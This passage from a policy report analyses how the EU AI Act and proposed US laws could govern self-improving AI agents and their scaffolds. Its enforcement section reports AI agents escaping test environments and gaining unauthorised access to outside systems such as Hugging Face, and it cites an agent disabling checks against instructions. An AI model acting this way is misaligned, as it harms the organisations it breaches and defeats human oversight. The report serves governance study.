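| Due for release in the EU later | Yes, and some of them before release |
| Never released | Disputed |

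In the first situation, the Act already covers the model, and the private scaffold is a new way of using it. Signatories of the Code of Practice must monitor such use and may have to update their Model Report.

The European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. This makes it difficult for a developer to argue that its internal model is not the one it sells if both come from the same large pre-training run. For example, if a developer releases a model and then trains it further to make a stronger version for its own researchers, the stronger version is still the released model under the guidelines. A model from a new pre-training run would be separate, and the developer could keep it off the market.

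Rewriting a scaffold does not involve a pre-training run. An agent that starts with a released model and changes only its scaffold still contains that released model, however many times it rewrites the scaffold.

For a model due for release, some duties can apply before training ends, such as the duty to notify the Commission about a model above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission told Soares (2026), as reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the other safety duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

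That statement leaves open how the Act applies to a model that its developer never releases. A company becomes a provider under the Act only when it places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service. Until then, it has no provider duties at any stage of the lifecycle.

### The argument for covering unreleased models

Pistillo identifies four ways in which Article 2(1) could cover internal agents:

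| Ground in Article 2(1) | How it could apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a system into service | The developer supplies the agent to its own staff in the EU | It depends on use in the EU |
| Placing a system on the market | The developer supplies the agent for use in its own business, which is a commercial setting | It stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| Being a deployer in the EU | The developer's EU office or staff use the agent | It leads only to a deployer's duties |
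| Using a system's output in the EU | The agent runs abroad, and staff in the EU use its research results | It covers the system but not clearly the model |

The second ground draws on other EU rules. The Blue Guide on EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of placing something on the market, and it would leave little difference between the two events.

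All four grounds concern systems, so another step is needed to reach the duties on models. Pistillo finds it in recital 97, which covers a provider that "integrates an own model into its own AI system". Once that system is on the market or in service, the recital treats the model as being on the market too. In Case A, the argument would run as follows:

1. The developer adds a scaffold to its unreleased model, which creates an AI system.
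2. It supplies the system to its own staff in the EU and so puts it into service.
3. Under recital 97, the model inside the system now counts as being on the market.
4. The model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the developer has the duties for systemic-risk models.

On this argument, the scaffold brings the model under the Act, even though searching for a better scaffold almost certainly adds nothing to the training-compute total. A model can do little research without tools, permissions and access to the company's code, so nearly every useful internal agent would pass the first step.

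The second step excludes more. If the developer's staff use the agent only in California, the developer has not put it into service in the EU, and the recital does not clearly apply. Sending the agent's results to a European office might bring the system under the Act through the fourth ground, but would not obviously place the model on the market.

Pistillo also argues from the purpose of the Act. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to agents built on narrower, usually weaker models and leave out the most capable ones. This argument is a good reason to prefer the broad reading where the text allows it. It is less persuasive as evidence of what lawmakers intended, since they added the rules on models late and may not have considered internal use.

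### The case against

Opponents can start with the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which includes "putting into service" for systems but not for models. A court could assume that lawmakers left it out for models on purpose. Pistillo's argument linking systems and models relies on a recital, which cannot override an article. Pistillo uses the same principle to reject a broad research exemption that recital 109 seems to offer.

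However, another sentence in recital 97 excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil bases its advice on this exclusion. Its *Are you a GPAI model provider* answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

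The sentence is a serious problem for the broadest version of Pistillo's argument. Companies almost always use a model inside some kind of system, so if every internal system brought its model fully under the Act, the exclusion for internal processes would exclude almost nothing. Pistillo quotes the sentence only in a footnote and does not resolve the conflict.

The two parts of the recital can still be consistent. Putting the model into an internal system could count as placing it on the market, and the exclusion could then remove the duties where the use is not essential. The recital's next sentence adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. If this sentence limits the exclusion, the Act would still cover the developer in Case A even if its internal use were not essential. An opponent would reply that the "relevant" duties still begin only when a model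 reaches the market.

The argument for coverage is therefore stronger for systemic-risk models than for ordinary ones, and strongest when the developer's staff use the agent in the EU. It is weak if the developer never releases the model and uses it only outside the EU. No court has ruled on these questions.

### Is AI research essential to a service?

The European Commission's guidelines reduce the disagreement. Under them, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. Weil accepts that a company becomes a provider in those cases. Pistillo cites the same example to support a broad reading but quotes only the words "used for internal processes", which makes the guideline look wider than it is.

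Whether AI research is essential depends on how strictly courts apply the word. A strict test would ask whether the company could still provide its present products if the agent stopped work tomorrow. A looser one would ask whether the company relies on the agent to keep producing things it can sell. Some invented examples show where the two would differ:

| What the internal agent does | Strict test | Looser test |
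|---|---|---|
| Repairs the servers on which a chatbot runs, with no staff able to take over | Essential | Essential |
| Designs and runs most training experiments for the next commercial model | Not essential | Probably essential |
| Suggests a few experiments, which engineers could easily devise themselves | Not essential | Not essential |
| Studies how a small experimental model works, with no product in view | Not essential | Not essential |

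Pistillo's example of AlphaEvolve, which has made Google's data centres and AI training more efficient, falls between these. Customers benefit from the added efficiency, but the data centres would run without AlphaEvolve, so it would fail the strict test and might fail the looser one.

The strict test fits the word "essential" better, and under it most AI research would fall outside the guideline. But there is a good argument for the looser test. A developer's business is to keep selling better models, and it makes them through research, so a company whose agents do most of that research could hardly call them a minor internal convenience.

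Under the looser test, a better scaffold could change a model's legal position without any new training. An agent might start by suggesting occasional experiments, then improve its scaffold until the company hands it most of the work. At some point its use would become essential, but the Act sets no measurable threshold for this.

The condition about people's rights is easier to apply. An internal agent that ranks applicants for research jobs affects their rights, so its model would count as being on the market. An agent that only writes training code normally would not affect anyone's rights, but if it reached an outside system and copied personal data, the developer would find that much harder to argue.

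### Two exemptions for research

Even if internal use falls within Article 2(1), a developer could rely on the exemption in Article 2(6), which concerns the purpose a model or system is built for, or the one in Article 2(8), which concerns work done on it before use.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow. Under recital 25, any other AI system that people use for research remains subject to the Act. A general-purpose model that a company also sells as a chatbot would not qualify, even if one team used it only for experiments.

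The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to interpret the difference, because it has a similar distinction. Under REACH, work is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Developing a product or improving its production counts as product-oriented, even if the work is highly technical.

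By analogy, Pistillo suggests looking at the scale and purpose of AI research. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw, to study how the flaw behaves, would be scientific. OpenAI's experiment with a model similar to the outdated GPT-2, in which it forced most of the weights to zero to make the computation easier to follow, would also be scientific. Finding a better reinforcement-learning method for current products, or making fuller use of graphics chips, would be product-oriented. On this view, the exemption would rarely help the developer in Case A, whose agents work on AI that it hopes to sell.

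Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, so size cannot determine whether work counts as scientific research. The purpose of the work is not always clear either, since an agent might discover a new way for models to learn that the company later uses in its products. The EU's data-protection law also defines scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A developer could use that definition to argue that its AI research is scientific even though the developer expects to profit.

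If a developer builds a scaffold around a general-purpose model solely for scientific research, the system might be exempt even though the model is not, because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models". Pistillo leaves this question open. The reading that exempts the system could help the university laboratory in Case C. The developer in Case A could use it to argue that including a model in an exempt system cannot count as placing the model on the market.

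Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, including product-oriented work, "prior to" a system or model being placed on the market or put into service. A company that ran a loop like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, using benchmark tasks to find a better agent, would be developing a system. Once its engineers used the resulting agent for their ordinary work, the company would have put the system into service and the exemption would end.

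It can be hard to tell when a self-improving agent is put into service, because some improve by doing real work. The better view is that the first real use counts, since under the Blue Guide a product goes into service when its end user first uses it in the EU for its intended purpose. Later rewrites would no longer come "prior to" that first use, unless one changed the agent so much that it became a new system. A developer whose staff depended on an agent could therefore not call it a prototype indefinitely.

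### The first enforcement test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, Google reported a similar incident involving a Gemini model and three companies.

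OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to press reports cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said without naming the companies that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

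The companies' best defence is the exemption in Article 2(8). Some lawyers argue that it puts both incidents beyond the Act's reach because they happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, also says that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions", because the Act is product legislation and depends on events such as a product being placed on the market.

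The argument for enforcement relies on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests checking whether they kept their commitments under it.

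An earlier incident gives some indication of the Commission's view. In May, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. If the Commission believes a report was due, it does not consider all activity during testing exempt.

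How far the exemption protects OpenAI depends largely on which models took part. If a model was already on the EU market, the exemption offers little protection for later tests, because they did not come before its release. But according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". For that model, the Commission may need an argument like Pistillo's. The Commission would have a stronger case if OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using the model in their ordinary work, because it would then have been part of a system in service.

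The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside a laboratory. An agent that unexpectedly leaves a simulated environment does not fit that description well, even if it reaches real systems.

A decision on these incidents might not settle Case A. Agents that do a company's research every day are in use rather than being tested, so Article 2(8) protects them less. The Commission could therefore lose on the testing exemption and still have a good argument about internal agents. If it won by relying on the lifecycle of released models, the decision would give little guidance on a model that a developer never releases.

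The available remedies also suit released models better. The AI Office can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but none of these measures would stop a company from using an unreleased model internally. An order to reduce risks could do more. Pandit suggests that regulators might require a company to cut a model's internet access until it has fixed a safety problem. Pandit also warns that a provider under investigation could say it has shut down that model and now uses another.

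Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected any organisations based in the EU.

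## What new rules could reach self-improving agent systems?

New rules could reach many self-improving agents if they applied to the companies that build or run the agents rather than to model training. Large developers are the easiest to cover, because there are few of them and they can readily keep the records an inspector would want. Start-ups are harder to cover without also burdening ordinary software firms. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware is the hardest to reach, since a regulator may never learn that it exists.

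Writers on AI policy disagree about whether the law should apply to the model, to the system and its uses, or to the company. That choice largely determines which agents a rule can cover.

### Keeping the model as the target

Every scaffold depends on a model, and a regulator can keep track of the few companies able to train a frontier model but not of everyone who writes a scaffold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, although they want to regulate companies instead of models.

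*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was an early proposal for rules on the most capable models. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three practical reasons for using training compute to identify those models: compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, regulators can measure it fairly easily, and a rule based on it could work alongside rules on AI chips. Caputo (2025) adds that this approach places burdens on the large companies best able to bear them rather than on users.

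Rules for models can also affect scaffolds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model wrote every change to the agent's code. If a developer trained its model not to disable logs or widen its own permissions, that training would carry over to every scaffold built around the model, including those in Cases B and C. The training could still fail, because agents sometimes disable checks despite instructions not to, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the group in Case C could retrain the weights.

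The main weakness of this position is that capability depends less and less on training run size. Caputo sees growing evidence that the era of ever-larger pre-training runs is ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

They also consider automated research in which a model above the threshold discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the duties attached to the old model also apply to the new one. The same question arises when a scaffold is improved without any new training. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) rewrote the scaffold and o3-mini did the tasks, so a rule that covered only the Claude model would not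 have covered the agent that improved.

### Regulating systems and their uses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that most safety questions make no sense without specifying where and how people will use a model. Their main example is a phishing email, which may just mention a deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails altogether.

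Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

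This argument applies well to scaffolds. A tool that finds security flaws is useful to a company checking its own code but dangerous when used on someone else's network. If an agent writes itself such a tool, a regulator needs to know which systems the agent can reach, which depends on its scaffold and permissions rather than its weights.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss misuse by people, and say their argument applies less strongly to problems such as accidents and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). A self-improving agent could cause harm that no user intended. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow some exceptions, such as training models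 to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a user can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training. They also think rules on uses can burden far more people than rules on models. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs, credit and other services. On their reading, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it determines who sees the ad.

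Self-improvement poses a further difficulty for laws based on uses. Such a law has to name the uses in advance, as the EU's high-risk list does, and software development is too common and usually too harmless to be an obvious candidate.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which a company's own features, such as its research spending, determine whether the law applies. They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a whole institution because a failure elsewhere in the bank can make its products risky overnight. An agent that rewrites its scaffold every night is more like a bank's products than a drug.

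Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Each company would have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models or systems, and how it had tested for them. Between these reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a substantial risk of severe harm.

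The second duty would apply whether the company trained a new model, changed an old one or put an existing model into a new system, so nobody would have to decide whether a new scaffold creates a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new capabilities would remain difficult, but they attribute this difficulty to the technology rather than to legal definitions.

Their sample wording, however, counts only spending on work intended to "develop or train one or more advanced artificial intelligence models", so a company that spent $1 billion on scaffolds for rented models might not qualify. They present the wording as an illustration, and adding "or agent systems" would largely solve the problem.

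A small firm would fall below the $1 billion threshold in any case. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000, so a company could pay for 45,000 such runs before reaching the threshold. Even the developer in Case A might not qualify, since Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million.

A company could also try to evade the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law by treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. If dangerous systems from smaller developers became common, they think entity-based rules would still be necessary but might not be enough.

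Lawmakers could also combine a model threshold with duties on the whole company. California's SB 53 already does some of this. It uses training compute and revenue to identify large developers, then requires them to manage the risks of internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a combination a sensible intermediate step.

Gardhouse and colleagues support part of their diagnosis. They argue that rules built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when agents operate in the real world, and that occasional checks do not give regulators the tools to oversee agents or intervene in their actions.

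Two proposals would make oversight of companies more continuous. One is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering one for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules and could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear the industry would capture such a body or its rules would be stifling.

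The other is a permanent team of government supervisors for each company. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites a suggestion that supervisors should be able to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the deployment of a model. Supervisors who follow a company's work all year do not need a legal definition of when an agent has changed. But this power would not stop the developer in Case A from using an agent internally unless the law counted internal use as deployment.

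### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to companies too, but it is voluntary. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord is about AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

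Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
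- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these teams

The developer in Case A could hardly keep these commitments without looking at its agents' scaffolds. A model's capabilities in practice depend partly on its tools, and an agent needs tools to enter another company's systems. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask for a history of scaffold changes. But none of the four layers specifically covers agents that rewrite themselves, and the auditor reports to the company's board rather than to a regulator.

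The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the Accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

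Voluntary commitments may not last. The advocacy group ARI says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its safety commitments in the past two years. The Accord adds outside auditors, who could notice if a company stopped keeping its promises, but the public might not hear about it.

In Case B, the start-up has not signed the Accord, so the commitments affect it only through whatever monitoring the model's developer does. They do not affect the group in Case C.

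### Five possible duties

Lawmakers could design binding rules for self-improving agents in several ways, and the table shows how each might work. Which cases a rule covers depends partly on whether it exempts small firms.

| Duty | What triggers it | Who must comply | What an inspector would see | Cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and review changes | An agent saves a lasting change to its own scaffold | Whoever runs the rewriting process | Every version of the scaffold, test results and review decisions | A, and B unless exempt; C only on paper |
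| Get human approval | An agent is about to start using a change to its own code | Whoever runs the agent | Who approved the change, when, and on what evidence | A, and B unless exempt; C only on paper |
| Reassess the agent | Its test score has risen by a set amount since the last assessment | Whoever supplies the agent or uses it internally | Both sets of results and the scaffolds used | A, and B unless exempt; C only on paper |
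| Report high inference compute | Running models takes more than a set amount of compute | Whoever runs the models, or the firm that rents out the chips | Chip hours, token counts and bills | A; B mainly through the model's developer; C rarely |
| Report on automated AI research | The company is above a size limit, and a reporting date arrives | Large developers | Estimates of how much research agents do, and how much of it people review | A |

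### Logging and reviewing changes

A law could require companies to log every change to a scaffold but review only the changes that affect permissions, monitoring or safety tests, or that sharply improve performance. The obvious objection is that scaffolds are ordinary software, which engineers edit every day. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think it makes little sense to require significant disclosures whenever someone makes a minor change to a scaffold. That is a good argument against reporting each change to a regulator, but a weak one against keeping a record, because programmers already use version-control software that saves every edit.

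It is harder to say which changes an agent made "itself". For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent to improve one of its own tools, glance at the result and accept it. A simple rule would cover any lasting change that an agent writes to its own scaffold, whoever asked for it, but not changes that engineers write by hand.

This rule would still produce some useless records. Claude Code saves notes to a file as it works, and a company with thousands of users would have to log a great many of these notes. Lawmakers could exempt notes and cover only code and standing instructions. But the hyperagents' memory file stored lessons for later rewrites, so that exemption would leave out part of how those agents improved.

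A log of scaffold changes could help investigators work out which rewrite led to an incident, but only if the agent cannot edit the log. Some American lawmakers have proposed a related duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require incident reporting and preserve forensic records, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors.

A log also helps only after the fact. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing past decisions becomes an ineffective way to manage risk once AI acts autonomously. An agent could install a bad tool and use it hundreds of times before anyone opened the log.

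### Human approval before a change

Approval addresses that problem by stopping the change until a person has reviewed it. The amount of review work depends mostly on where in the process the law requires approval. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 80 iterations in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the reviews would take about 20 hours and add little to the cost of the run. But if the start-up in Case B had 1,000 customers whose agents each rewrote themselves every night, the company would need 250 hours of review a day, or about 30 full-time staff.

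Few reviewers would stay attentive for long under that workload. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI's recommendations may start to rubber-stamp them instead of using their own judgement. An inspector could check how long each approval took and how often reviewers refused a change. If a company had approved 10,000 changes and refused none, its reviews would probably be a weak safeguard.

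A better rule would let agents experiment in an isolated test environment and require approval only before a new version does real work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only about half of the child agents could still edit code, so reviewing every one would have wasted much of the effort. The reviewer should also see test results, because the code alone can be misleading. Many later Darwin Gödel Machine agents built on an improvement that was just a command to replace a single piece of text. However, the test environment would have to be secure, and AI agents escaped from several such environments in 2026.

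### Reassessment after a rise in performance

A duty to reassess an agent when its performance changes would cover improvements from any source, including better weights, a better scaffold or more compute per task. The main design problem is how to define a large enough change. The figures for two coding agents show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Agent | Change in score | Rule A: a rise of 10 points | Rule B: a quarter of failures removed |
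|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0% → 50.0% | Triggered (30 points) | Triggered (38%) |
| MemCoder | 68.4% → 77.8% | Not triggered (9.4 points) | Triggered (30%) |

A rule based on points becomes harder to trigger as agents improve, and an agent that scores 95% cannot gain 10 points. A rule based on failures avoids this problem, but when scores are near the top, results on a few tasks can trigger it.

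Chance is a problem for both rules. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% and never changes, and the company tests it twice, each time on 50 new tasks. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10,

or 10 points. The second score would therefore be at least 10 points higher about one time in six, although nothing had improved. With 500 tasks in each test, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and a false alarm of that size would happen less than once in 1,000 times. A legal trigger therefore needs a large test, which makes it more expensive to check every new version.

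Ball and Ramakrishnan object that any law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous property rewards developers for not looking. A company could avoid reassessment by testing rarely or using a weak scaffold. The law could reduce this incentive by fixing the test dates and letting an outside evaluator choose the tests. Capability tests could also decide which developers a law covers. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have federal evaluators develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks.

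### An inference-compute threshold

A threshold for inference compute looks like the natural counterpart to one for training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that reasoning models such as o1 reliably do better on many tasks when they run for longer before answering, so the compute used to run a model can affect its capabilities.

The trouble is that total inference compute mostly reflects how many customers a company has. Take a chatbot with 100 million users, each of whom accounts for 10,000 tokens a day, and a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb for inference, the service uses

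2 × (200 × 10^9) × (10^8 × 10^4) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

The compute used by the chatbot's customers would pass 10^25 FLOP in 25 days without any improvement in the chatbot. A large scaffold search of 100 billion tokens on the same model would use less compute than those customers use in two and a half hours. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that if the law counted all the compute used to run models that keep learning after release, the threshold would cover so many models that it would no longer distinguish the most capable.

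Lawmakers could instead count only the compute a company uses to improve its agents. But such searches need so little compute that the threshold would have to be very low. On the model in Case C, the roughly 84 million tokens that Hyperagents used would take about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. A single A100 chip can perform that much computation in about ten hours at its rated speed. A threshold low enough to cover this would also cover almost any university laboratory. The company would also have to separate research from ordinary use in its records, and an inspector could not easily check that split from chip hours or bills.

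Compute per task is a more useful measure, because it does not grow with the number of customers. If an agent starts using ten times as much compute on each task, it may be trying many solutions and picking the best. That could be a reason to test it again, as the EU's Code of Practice suggests, but an agent can also improve while using less compute. SICA's formula, for example, rewarded agents for cutting their cost and time.

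### Reporting on automated AI research

A large developer could also report how much of its research its agents do. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have introduced a bill for this purpose, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, describes the bill's three main parts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would monitor how well AI systems can develop later models. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no person reviews. Tests before release would also have to measure how well a model can do AI research by itself.

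These reports would suit Case A because they cover work inside the company and do not depend on a release. They could show that agents had taken over most of the work on their own scaffolds, which a training-compute total cannot. An evaluator would also see the methods behind the estimates, so a company could not simply supply a reassuring number.

But the bill focuses on agents that develop later AI *models*, so a company might leave out work on scaffolds unless CAISI's questions clearly included it. The right to ask for figures is part of the testing agreements between developers and the government, and may therefore cover only companies that have one. The bill also only requires companies to provide information, so the agency would learn about a sudden acceleration but could not use the bill to stop it.

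### Small firms, academics and open-weight users

A duty on everyone who runs a self-modifying agent would cover far more people than lawmakers probably intend. Even a student could repeat a small version of the published experiments. A size limit like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would exempt the student, but also the start-up in Case B.

As a compromise, the duty could depend on what the agent can do to other people. A start-up would have to log and approve changes if its agent could act on customers' systems, while a laboratory that kept its agents in an isolated environment would be exempt. The rule would still cover many small software firms, so the duty would have to be light. It would be reasonable to require a small firm to keep version histories and test new releases, but not to carry out a full risk assessment after every rewrite.

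Lawmakers could also reach these systems through the model's developer. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. In Case B, the host is the developer, which could require its customers to keep logs and cut off any that refused. The developer would still see only part of the agent, and it might learn more about a customer's product than the customer wants, especially if the two companies compete.

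In Case C, the group hosts the model itself, so this duty would have it monitor itself. If the group rented chips, the cloud company could see how much compute it used, but an eight-chip server running for nine weeks looks much the same whether it is improving an agent or answering customers' questions. If the group owned its chips, there would be no cloud company to report it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to risks from systems behind the frontier. If such systems became extremely dangerous, they say, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models. They warn that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They have more confidence in protecting critical infrastructure against attack, which doesn't depend on the authorities finding the attacker. For that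 reason, it also doesn't help a regulator monitor how the attacker's agents improve.

### Bills that would restrict self-improvement itself

Some American lawmakers want to ban certain kinds of self-improvement instead of monitoring them. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays CNBC's account of a summary of the bill, which would prohibit any model from recursively improving itself, and from altering its main goals or the controls people use to contain it and shut it down. The ban would stay in force until the government set up safeguards and a new agency gave its approval. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory, and employees who disabled logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties.

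It is unclear whether the ban on self-improvement would cover scaffolds. A company whose agents rewrote only their scaffolds could argue that the model itself had not improved. It could also dispute that its agents had improved "recursively", which normally means that each improvement helps produce the next. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench appears to have come from ordinary search, so a company with similar results could claim that its process was mostly not recursive. If Khanna wants to include scaffolds, the bill should refer to agent systems and define improvement to include changes to prompts, tools and control code.

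The ban on changing controls would reach scaffolds more clearly. Containment and shutdown controls are usually in the software around a model, so an agent that gave itself forbidden internet access would probably break the rule even if its weights stayed the same.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader ban in the same month. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. A summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks. Adding a new scaffold is one of the easiest modifications, so a system could fall under the ban before anyone had built the scaffold that would give it those abilities.

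The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to modify their own functions. This wording almost certainly covers scaffold-only self-improvement, but it may be too broad. Any coding agent with permission to edit its own files arguably has that capacity, even if it never uses it. Read literally, the ban could apply to all three cases and to many products already on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors may intend a narrower meaning, but the definition would have to make that clear.

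Other bills are closer to ordinary oversight. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department could presumably use that power against a model whose agents had become dangerous through a new scaffold, though the bill would not restrict self-improvement itself.

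The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for training compute, but its wording also refers to systems. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises its evaluation programme as applying to companies that "substantially modify" advanced AI systems as well as those that build them. A major scaffold rewrite could count as substantial modification. The start-up in Case B might then have to take part if its agent used a model above the threshold, but the group in Case C probably would not, because its model took far less compute to train.

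Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligent AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies made a more limited request in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such pacing could cover agents that improve only their scaffolds, but inspectors would need a way to detect this work in other countries, where it might use only a few chips. Trump has shown little interest in international controls,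 and in September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.
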